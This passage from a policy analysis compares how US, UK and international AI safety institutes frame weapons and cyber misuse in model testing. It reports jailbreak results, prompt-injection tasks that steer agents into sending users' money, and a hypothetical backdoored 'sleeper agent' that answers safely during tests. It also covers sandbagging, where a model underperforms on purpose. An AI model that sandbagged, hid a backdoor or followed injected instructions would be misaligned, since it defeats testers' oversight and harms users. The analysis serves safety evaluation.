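*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examined the kind of safeguard Moonshot used for Kimi K3.1 Pro, leaving dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI's *Trends Report* had called the early evidence for this method promising but uncertain.

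The researchers trained protein models of five sizes, with and without filtering out data on viral proteins, and compared how well they predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest size to the largest, the models' correlation with laboratory measurements for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Filtering therefore removed more ability from larger models. It made almost no difference for other proteins.

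It was also easy to undo. Further training on the missing data restored the largest model's performance for at most about $80 of rented computing, not counting the expertise and work needed to assemble the data. The cost rose with model size, and the largest model had only three billion parameters, so a much bigger one might cost considerably more to retrain.

In both studies, the person most likely to benefit is a competent scientist or programmer working without a specialist team. A beginner would not know what to do with a protein design tool, and a well-funded state can hire people to build one. The studies broaden the range of users that the institute's public work covers, again without mentioning nationality.

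### Results without names

UK AISI wrote that the *Trends Report* was meant to show general progress, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The report's charts show the best score reached by each date and do not name models or companies.

This anonymity helps the institute keep its access to unreleased models, which developers grant voluntarily and might withdraw if they expected a humiliating public ranking. It also prevents criminals from using the charts to choose the model with the weakest safeguards. But it cannot protect the institute's access from a decision by the American government. The Indian Express mentions reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

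Anonymity also makes some findings hard to interpret. UK AISI's testers needed ten minutes to get one leading system to answer requests about biological misuse, using a jailbreak that was already public. With another system, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak. The government's press release presented this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations", but the institute had compared "two leading systems" without naming their developers. If the systems came from different companies, the gap might show only that one company was more careful than the other.

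The institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. It would help a hospital or a regulator to know which systems these were, and whether an open-weight model got the best biology scores.

UK AISI names models in much of its other work, including its 2026 tests of the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It is most reluctant to name them in work on chemical and biological knowledge and on jailbreaks, where a name would most help an attacker. By contrast, CAISI's reports on Chinese models name every model but give little information about weapons.

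### How neutral is the British approach?

Kyle told his audience in Munich that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from". He had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. But he probably had Chinese models in mind, because he opened the speech with a reference to DeepSeek and praised American companies for taking security seriously. He said Britain would share the test results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly. He also urged "the democratic world" to maintain its leadership in AI, which resembles the competitive language of Trump's Action Plan, although Kyle named no rival.

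He did say that state-sponsored hackers were using AI to write malicious code, but he did not say who might build chemical or biological weapons. The Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, from April 2026, follows the same pattern. In it, officials blamed "hostile states and criminal actors" for the growing use of AI in cyber attacks, without naming a country. This was a government statement, though, not a description of the institute's tests.

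The institute's partners are less neutral than its published tests. Besides the defence laboratory, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's electronic intelligence agency, GCHQ. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, announced in October 2026, the two governments agreed to share sensitive reporting through Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The institute and its partners could be running classified tests of what a particular state's weapons programme would gain from a model. There is no public evidence of such tests, but outsiders would not expect to see any.

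AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* allows the easiest comparison between its framing and CAISI's. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks and on The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that AISI and CAISI also used to test Kimi K3. It then looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well.

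| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on the network attack | Cost of one attack run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | About $1.19 |

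From these results, UK AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 7-month figure slightly understates V4 Pro's lag, because V4 Pro did worse on the network attack than a model that was already seven months old and had not been among the best at hacking. The institute considered its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

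A model's low price can partly make up for its weaker skills. A run with Opus 4.5 cost about $85, enough for roughly 70 runs with V4 Pro at the advertised prices. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past refusals by asking again.

UK AISI sorted the models into open and closed and did not mention that both open ones were Chinese. It described the open models' lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. This is the same reasoning as the Action Plan's preview argument, except that the threat is anyone who downloads the model rather than a foreign adversary. The institute cautioned that the results do not measure abilities other than hacking.

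CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 the same month and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. But NIST charted it against "the most capable U.S. and PRC models", so CAISI's lag is how far Chinese models trail American ones, while UK AISI's is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The findings were similar because the best closed models were American and the best open ones were Chinese. If an American company released an open-weight model as good as the best closed ones, UK AISI's lag would fall to zero and CAISI's would not change. If a Chinese company matched the American leaders but kept its model closed, CAISI's lag would disappear, but British defenders would have as much time to prepare as before.

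## How do the international institutes describe the danger?

CAISI and UK AISI both belong to the International Network. CAISI tracks competition with China and UK AISI rarely mentions it, so the network's joint documents have to suit both. The members describe misuse in general terms, and their founding statements name no hostile state. Their published joint tests have not covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The members have mostly agreed on how to run a test, and each government decides for itself whose misuse to focus on.

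### Ten members, without China

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced the Network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy had signed its founding document, the Seoul Statement, and were potential members. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the list the US government confirmed that September left out both countries, with Kenya as the last member. The others are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany may still join, since LawAI reports that the country's planned institute is meant to become a member.

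The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the United States was the first chair, and the Network would work on synthetic content (such as deepfakes), model testing and risk assessment. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. Britain became Network Coordinator in December 2025 and kept the role in 2026.

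Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence" because China had attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, in 2023. CSIS recommended the Network to American officials partly as a way to extend US leadership in AI governance. Its main example was a chance to influence the European Union's rules for American developers, so China was not the only rival it had in mind.

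China has since promoted a separate body. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports the body's founding agreement and a speech in which President Xi Jinping promised five years of support for AI in developing countries.

### Misuse without a named enemy

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety". The network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) says more about danger, stating that people could misuse advanced AI "accidentally or intentionally" in ways that are difficult to predict. Neither document names a hostile state, and the joint statement names no weapon. The joint statement lists Biden's term "dual-use foundation models" among several names for advanced AI, but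 omits his example of non-experts building CBRN weapons.

The members agreed that a good risk assessment should guide decisions, be as transparent as possible, cover a broad range of harms, draw on many kinds of expertise, continue throughout a system's life, and be reproducible. Members could prioritize risks by how severe and likely the harm was and how well society could withstand it, and could decide in advance how much risk to tolerate.

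These criteria don't favour any country, but nobody can apply them to weapons without assuming a threat actor. For a model *m*, the expected harm that it adds is

$$\text{added harm}(m) = \sum_a N_a \, U(a,m) \, H_a$$

where $N_a$ is the number of actors of type $a$ who try to build a weapon, $U(a,m)$ is the uplift each gets from the model, and $H_a$ is the average harm that follows if one succeeds. Suppose that 1,000 novices try, the model raises each one's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, and a success would kill 50 people. The model then adds five expected deaths. Suppose it also raises one state laboratory's chance by two percentage points, and the resulting weapon would kill 10,000 people. If the state would certainly use the weapon, that adds 200 expected deaths. If there is only a 1% chance that it would, the figure is two.

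Two institutes could therefore follow the joint statement and still disagree about which actor matters more. Their disagreement would depend on a state's intentions, which testing a model cannot measure. The members also wrote that each would "retain flexibility" to conduct and adapt risk assessments within its own domestic framework, so CAISI can assess "adversary" systems without departing from what the Network agreed.

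### Three joint tests

The Network published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Published | Models | Subjects | Named participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore, with input from other members |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages | Every member except the US |
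| July 2025 | Several open and closed models, unnamed | Agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking | Every member except the US |

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model's scores on school mathematics problems initially differed by more than five percentage points between institutes. The institutes compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's output and extracted its answers differently. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two.

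Scores on the reading test differed partly because some testers worked harder to get good answers. The American testers had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, and it scored 82.7. The Singaporean and British testers both used basic instructions, and it scored 77.5 and 73.3 respectively.

Differences like these would matter much more in a weapons test. Several governments might, for example, agree to require extra safeguards for any model that scored 80% on a set of virology questions. If their testers' methods differed as much as they did on the reading test, the same model could need the safeguards in Washington but not in London.

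The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for the second exercise, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates to 10 February 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. In some languages, including Malay and Mandarin, models began with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. A tester working in only one language could miss this, regardless of who the user was.

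The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The institutes took many of them from AILuminate, a set of safety tests, but left out its category for CBRN and explosive weapons.

The third exercise came closest to weapons, because it included hacking. The British institute led that part, and testers from Britain, Australia and the European Union ran two open models on two public benchmarks. One was Cybench, the set of puzzles that CAISI later used to compare DeepSeek with American models. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, raising the limit on the text the models could process and produce from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt led to almost no extra successes. Faults in the simulated computers appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may be too low.

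Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks. In some tasks, a criminal user asked the agent for help, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a file contained hidden instructions to send an innocent user's money or data to someone else. Agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks. The best rate for either model in any language was about 57%. For a few combinations of model and type of risk, the rate reached 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier conversational test, though the models and tasks were different. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) refers to "malicious actors" and to the worry that agents will help fraudsters, but it does not link either to a country.

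### Why there was no joint test for CBRN weapons

The institutes themselves gave one reason, that they were more interested in improving their methods than in the results. In 2024 they suspected that the mathematics and reading tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between good models, but they used them anyway because the aim was to practise working together. They chose fraud and data leaks for the third exercise after looking at research on agents and at common real-world risks, and they drew mostly on public datasets.

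A good set of questions about making a pathogen more dangerous is harder for ten governments to share than a public dataset, because the questions are themselves sensitive and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. The Canadian institute addresses this problem in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED). According to AISI's summary, the paper advises evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods but to withhold CBRN and cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks.

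Despite the secrecy, the American and British institutes jointly tested two American models for biology skills in the last months of 2024. Around the same time, they worked with Singapore to test Llama on school mathematics problems. The two institutes were evidently willing to run biology tests with each other, though the wider Network did not run any publicly.

Unequal expertise probably made a joint weapons test harder too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes Kenya's part in the second exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff checked and analyzed the Kiswahili answers, but Singapore ran the models and built the scoring tools, and Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures. A weapons test would require scarcer resources than fluent speakers, including secure computers, specialists with security clearances and, to test closed models without their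 safeguards, the developers' cooperation.

Nuclear weapons present a further difficulty because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States, Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons, to help states without them make any. Sharing a realistic set of questions about weapon design could give the other members that help.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advises the Network to choose work that is urgent, suits the institutes' skills and benefits from collaboration. Weapons testing is urgent, but it benefits much less from collaboration if members cannot show one another the test questions. The published exercises don't rule out private tests by smaller groups of members.

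### From safety to measurement

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's "evolving priorities" and the speed of AI development. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress".

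The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. Commerce had told CAISI to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI can probably support an agreement on how to measure a model more easily than one on what makes a model dangerous, because a foreign regulator could turn the latter into a rule.

In February 2026 the Network published a list of points its members agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recommends setting a clear objective before testing, explaining methods well enough for others to repeat the work, reporting uncertainty, and considering different languages and cultures. NIST's announcement of the list has a narrower title, which refers only to automated evaluations.

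One question the members left open was whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. For example, a novice might get instructions for a toxin from a chatbot, buy the ingredients, make the toxin and poison people. Such a theory depends on a user, so by not settling this question, the members also left open whether a tester has to specify a threat actor at all.

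The institutes were firmer in their 2024 joint statement, which said that anyone who estimates that a system poses a risk should connect the estimate to the harm that would follow in real use. Their later doubt was sensible, because some evaluations only measure a skill, such as how well a model does mathematics, and involve no claim about harm. The 2026 list also says that evaluators who do make claims about real-world effects should justify them explicitly.

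The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators and covers only automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It does not cover how to interpret the results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents, assessments by subject experts and human uplift studies, all of which weapons testers rely on heavily.

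Some of its advice would still improve a weapons test. Testers who adjust a model's instructions until it does well should report its score on different questions. They should use a handful of questions for exploration, roughly 70% to 80% for adjusting the instructions, and 20% to 30% for the final score. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on and explain why. Such a record would have settled the doubt about filters in CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek comparison.

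The members also warned that automating grading can push testers towards whatever a computer can score easily. This is a serious problem when testing for weapons risks, since a computer can grade an answer to a chemistry question but not a novice's attempt to do the chemistry.

### Who chooses the threat actor?

The move to measurement made the Network's work more neutral in a limited sense, because a score on a set of chemistry questions is the same whether the user is British, Chinese or American. But two members could follow the guidance exactly, both find that a model scores 67%, and still draw different conclusions. One might conclude that a poisoner could get competent advice, and the other that a foreign weapons laboratory would learn nothing new. The guidance helps make their scores comparable, but it doesn't help anyone choose between these conclusions.

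Comparable scores are just as useful for ranking countries. The guidance says an evaluation might be run, for example, to compare the capabilities of different models or to assess a model's cyber misuse risk. CAISI could compare capabilities to measure how far Chinese models are behind American ones, and UK AISI could assess misuse risk without considering where a model was made.

The Network's recent documents are therefore better described as omitting threat actors than as treating them neutrally. The founders had already avoided naming an actor and had kept their freedom to assess risks in their own ways, so the change of name did not cause the omission. It did make the omission easier to maintain, because testers can measure an ability without saying whom it might help.

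France's institute has suggested a way to make the choice explicit. It advised evaluators with limited resources to first identify which decision a test will inform, who will make it, and what result would change it. An official deciding whether to tighten checks on DNA orders would have to think about DNA buyers, and so mostly about amateurs and small groups, while an official deciding what to tell a foreign government might need to consider a state laboratory.

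### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is separate from the Network. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. It reviews published evidence and includes no new tests of models. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel.

Bengio and his colleagues discuss weapons much more directly than the Network's joint documents. They describe how general-purpose AI can provide laboratory instructions and help users troubleshoot failed experiments. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They are cautious about how much AI raises the real danger, since an attacker still has to get materials and do the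 physical work, and there is little good evidence about those steps.

For biological and chemical weapons, the main distinction is between novices and people who already have expertise. Specialised biological tools, for example, are more useful to someone who knows what to do with the output. The authors mention states more readily when they discuss cyber attacks, reporting that both criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use AI. The evidence on cyber attacks is better because defenders can examine real intrusions and sometimes trace them to a government.

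The report compares countries on measures such as how many people use AI, which varies widely between rich and poor countries, but it does not estimate what any particular country's weapons programme would gain from a model.

### China's own wording

Chinese officials have used similar language about weapons. In September 2024, TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as missiles. The wording is so close to the definition in Biden's 2023 executive order that the drafters probably borrowed from it.

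A second version, from September 2025, describes how models learn basic weapons knowledge from their training data, and warns that extremist groups and terrorists could use this knowledge to acquire weapons. It does not specify the nationality of these groups and terrorists, just as UK AISI's tests do not specify the nationality of their threat actors.

China therefore shares the actor-neutral description of the danger, although it does not belong to the Network. However, any government can easily accept this description, because it can condemn terrorists without admitting anything about its own weapons laboratories. Published testing would be stronger evidence that China shares the concern, but Chinese developers publish very little of it.

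## What risks does each framing detect and miss?

For each type of actor, the harm a model adds is the number who try to build a weapon, multiplied by their uplift and by the harm one success would cause. An institute that tests for only one type of actor sees only part of the total.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 novices, 20 skilled groups and one state programme are each trying to build a weapon, and a new model helps them all. These numbers are invented.

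| Actor | Number trying | Chance of success without the model | Chance with it | Added successes | Share of added harm if all successes do equal harm | Share if a state's success does 20 times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.4 | 61.5% | 25% |
| Skilled groups | 20 | 1% | 2% | 0.2 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| State programme | 1 | 60% | 65% | 0.05 | 7.7% | 62.5% |

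If every success does the same harm, a test that counts only the state captures about 8% of the harm the model adds. The state's share rises to exactly half if its weapon does 12 times as much harm, and to about 63% if it does 20 times as much. At 20 times, a test that counts only novices captures a quarter of the added harm. Testing the model cannot show which multiple is right.

These shares also hold only if the state is certain to use its weapon. If the chance were only 5%, it would cancel out the factor of 20, and the state's share would return to 8%.

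The number of novices is also uncertain. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, so most people with the training evidently don't want to try. If only 100 novices try instead of 1,000, they add 0.04 successes, slightly fewer than the state does.

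A model could also change how many people try. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, allow for this by comparing the whole product with and without AI:

$$\text{added harm} = N_1 P_1 H_1 - N_0 P_0 H_0$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $P$ the chance that each succeeds and $H$ the harm of a success, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without AI. If the model's help attracted another 1,000 novices, the expected number of successes among all novices would rise from 0.1 to 1, an increase of 0.9 instead of 0.4. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, justified its threshold for novices partly because such a model "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to do this sort of damage. An uplift study cannot detect whether AI leads more people to make an attempt, because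 the researchers decide how many people take part.

Anterola and colleagues applied their method to hacking and estimated $67.9 billion a year in added harm, about 73% of it from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which take relatively little skill. But they divided the harm among types of attack themselves, and they call this result a modelling choice, not an independent finding. They did not calculate a figure for biology because there have been almost no sophisticated attacks from which to estimate any of the three terms. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly argues that capability results have to be turned into risk assessments before they can inform major policy decisions. Testing a model mainly helps estimate one of the three terms, the change in $P$.

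### How the actor changes the test

The choice of actor also largely determines how testers measure that change. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes criteria for a user with minimal training in a relevant science. The baseline is what that user could do with internet search, published research and community forums. To meet the criteria, the model has to teach as well as someone with a PhD used to explaining technical subjects to non-experts, and the weapon has to be capable of causing at least 100 casualties. Almost all of these criteria would have to change if the user were a state laboratory.

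The laboratory's baseline would include classified records, experienced staff and its own country's AI models. If those models are eight months behind the American ones, an American model gives the laboratory only the benefit of eight months of progress. CAISI publishes this capability lag as a measure of competition, but it would be more useful as part of the baseline for a weapons test.

The date of the baseline matters for novices too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a baseline of negligible or no AI use, and OpenAI's threshold for novices uses a baseline of the tools available in 2021. Testers who compare each model only with the one before it can miss a steady rise. If five successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, the total rise is ten points, but no single comparison shows much uplift.

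Testers also need different tasks for different actors, because actors get stuck at different points. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. They found that existing tests mostly cover planning and part of the design work, with no agreed AI tests for turning an agent into a weapon or delivering it. A novice would probably fail before those later stages, so a test for novices loses little by leaving them out, but they may be the only stages that a state programme has not yet solved.

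Money also raises the odds of success at each stage by letting an actor try more methods. If two independent methods each have a 10% chance of working, a state that tries both has a 19% chance of success, compared with 10% for a novice who can afford only one. Testers who consider only one method per stage will underestimate what a well-funded actor can do.

The kind of help that matters also differs between actors, since a weapons scientist doesn't need to be taught the basics. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a Chinese technical report, ranks threat actors from novices up to groups of hundreds of researchers. It lists novices among those who would gain from one AI capability, but not from another that experts expected to help skilled individuals and organised groups.

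*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts may use AI to move into neighbouring fields. A test on either complete beginners or biologists could understate how much AI helps a skilled chemist who turns to biology, because beginners lack the chemist's laboratory skills and biologists already know the biology.

Testers then have to decide how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose CBRN threshold concerns a "non-subject matter expert" and whose hacking threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor". Both thresholds require "material uplift", but the developer does not define "material".

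A numerical threshold is clearer, but it can exclude an actor whose chance of success is already high. Suppose testers raise the alarm when a model at least doubles someone's chance of success. In the invented example, the novices' chance rises fivefold and the skilled groups' chance doubles, so both would trigger the alarm. The state never could, because its chance starts at 60% and can't rise above 100%.

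The size of the harm being tested for can also affect which actors the tests cover. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises CAISI to rank biological risks by their outcomes, put pandemics first, and then work out which AI capabilities could lead to them. Starting a pandemic probably takes more skill than poisoning a few dozen people, so tests designed around pandemics would tend to focus on experts, even though ranking by outcome sounds neutral between actors.

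### Little public evidence about experts, less about states

Public evidence about uplift is limited, even for ordinary users. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that there have been few public, systematic attempts to measure it in working laboratories. Most studies have instead tested whether AI helps people plan an attack or write a protocol.

RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it used models from the summer of 2023. In a later UK AISI study, non-experts wrote better virus-recovery protocols with a model's help. That study is more relevant to current models, but it also concerns people without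 expertise.

Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic is the only developer that runs uplift trials with experts. Protocol scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the threshold of two that Anthropic had set in advance. The company judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the three models may not really differ. Outsiders cannot repeat the trials, and a model that recognises a test may perform worse in it than it would for a real user.

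States receive even less coverage. Anterola and colleagues judged state programmes to be outside the scope of the highest biological thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic, and found no equivalent at Google DeepMind.

Anthropic once added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026, the example in its upper threshold was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the company's policy, the test in a later version is whether a model could do the work of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this change a clarification.

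The latest wording is easier to test, since a company can compare its model with specialists but cannot recruit a foreign weapons programme. It also no longer names a state or a level of resources. The new threshold could miss a model that cannot replace the specialists but could still save several years for a programme that already employs them.

A government that focuses its testing on adversaries has almost no public evidence about what a rival's weapons scientists would gain from AI, though it may have classified evidence.

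### A model's nationality and its users

A developer's nationality is a poor predictor of who will use an open-weight model. A criminal in Manchester can download a model developed in Beijing as easily as a Chinese official can, and both can download one developed in California.

Tests of Chinese models still find weak safeguards that anyone could exploit. In CAISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, which is a useful warning about misuse. But an institute that wants such warnings should look for capable open-weight models with weak safeguards, wherever they come from. If it tested only Chinese models, it would miss an equally dangerous model from France.

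Anterola and colleagues adjust expected harm for how a developer releases a model. They give ordinary public access a value of 1 and more restricted access a lower value, and they allow a higher value for open weights. These values are their own assumptions. Their formula has no term for the developer's country.

The developer's nationality matters more if officials are concerned about what the developer might have built into the model, or want to know how soon a rival state will have a capability of its own. Both are good reasons to test Chinese models, regardless of who downloads them.

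### What a state might gain

The usual argument for concentrating on novices is that states already have the knowledge a chatbot could offer. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites state weapons programmes and terrorist plots to argue that knowledge alone is not enough, and adds that mass-casualty biological weapons are neither easy nor cheap to make. This suggests that a chatbot's advice won't help a novice much. It also means that even states with money and trained staff have had trouble making these weapons, so they could gain from AI that does more than give advice.

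*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats OpenAI's distinction between giving people access to known biological threats and helping them develop new ones. A state laboratory may need no help with a known agent but could still want help developing a new one. Hopkins likewise warns that some specialised biological models could make a weapon more harmful, for instance by helping to design a pathogen that resists existing treatments.

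An uplift study that measures only the chance of success would miss that effect. In the invented example, suppose that a design tool leaves the state's chance of success at 60% but doubles the harm its weapon would do, from 20 times a novice's to 40 times. The added harm is

$$0.6 \times (40 - 20) = 12$$

in units of one novice's success. The model in the table added 1.6 units across all three types of actor with the same factor of 20, so the tool adds more than seven times as much although it provides no uplift as testers usually define it.

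States could also gain speed. AISI suggests that AI might cut the time needed to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA) from weeks to days. A programme with several teams could then try many more designs, but a beginner with no laboratory would benefit little.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI helps states carry out cyber attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable institutions. They estimated that the AI available in 2025 increased harm most for amateur phishing and reduced it for top-level espionage. They found no clear relationship between attackers' skill and how much AI helped them.

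That fall is weak evidence that states gain nothing. Most of the estimates came from a language model simulating five cybersecurity experts. It generated the rationale that AI tools would hinder highly skilled spies, but it also produced narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. Human experts assessed only one of the same cases, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and they expected much larger increases in harm than the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative, and models have become much better at hacking since then. Their work isn't good grounds for assuming that either framing's threat actor gains the most.

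### Domestic models in a rival's hands

A government that tests only its rivals' models for weapons risks will overlook the models those rivals may most want to use. The strongest American models outperform the Chinese ones that CAISI has tested, so a Chinese weapons programme might gain more from an American model. It could download an open-weight model, use a closed one through an ordinary-looking account, or steal a closed model's parameters. Murray and colleagues mention state hackers using AI to develop malware and cite an OpenAI report, which suggests that some of this misuse involves American models.

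Theft is a particular problem because it gives the thief the same freedom to remove safeguards as someone who downloads an open-weight model.

Actor-neutral testing can fail here too. The earlier policy reproduced by ETO AGORA required stronger protection against misuse and theft for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make CBRN weapons. But the required security covered theft by non-state adversaries. A company could therefore test whether its model helps novices, find that it does, and add defences that would stop a criminal gang but perhaps not a foreign intelligence service.

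Adversary-centered testing does not have to ignore domestic models. As supporters of the American approach can point out, the Action Plan covers American models and treats them as a preview of what adversaries will soon have. But this reasoning only addresses what rivals will be able to build later, and a rival that steals an American model does not have to wait. To cover theft, testers would have to ask what the rival's scientists could do with the model immediately.

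### Backdoors, control and intent

In a normal misuse test, testers check whether the model helps a user who means harm. A model with a backdoor could instead cause harm through an innocent user. Hopkins describes a "sleeper agent" that a state could build to give safe answers during biosecurity tests. After release, when a scientist asked for something less dangerous, it could lead them to make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Testers could miss this danger whatever level of skill they assume a malicious user has.

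An institute can look for hidden behaviour without singling out any country. AISI studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its earlier tests and found none in which a model reasoned openly about sandbagging without being prompted to. However, its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. A model that a developer had trained to hide a trigger could be even harder to catch.

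Knowing who built a model helps testers decide where to look. Suppose a backdoor responds to three particular words in order, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. Testers trying a million combinations a day would need about 2,700 years to get through all trillion possible triggers. Intelligence about the developer might narrow the search to a few subjects or a few models. This is a good argument for an adversary-centered approach, although CAISI has not published a search for backdoors in any of the Chinese models it has assessed.

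A developer also keeps control of any model it runs as an online service. It can change the model after a test, read what customers send, or cut them off. CAISI did not use Z.ai's online service when it assessed GLM-5.2, and it cautioned that tests of such services might produce different results, especially for security and safeguards. The assessment therefore provides little evidence about the risks of relying on Z.ai, which are the risks that depend most on who the developer is.

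Finally, a government may have good evidence that a rival state is trying to make a particular chemical weapon, and it would be reckless to give that state no more weight than a hypothetical one. The government could run a neutral test and use this evidence when deciding how to respond, but only if the test covered the relevant skill, which a set of questions for novices probably would not. If testers instead design the test around the intelligence and it is wrong, they may spend months on a problem that nobody is trying to solve while neglecting a more common threat.

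### Trends without names

Trend data that doesn't name models can show that models in general are becoming more dangerous, but not which one needs action. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, argues that officials who can see new capabilities emerging can respond to real risks without imposing sweeping restrictions. To do that, they often need to know which model has the capability, and the charts in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* do not show this.

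AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on a science benchmark and their resistance to attacks. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A moderately capable model with poor safeguards might therefore need attention sooner than the most capable one.

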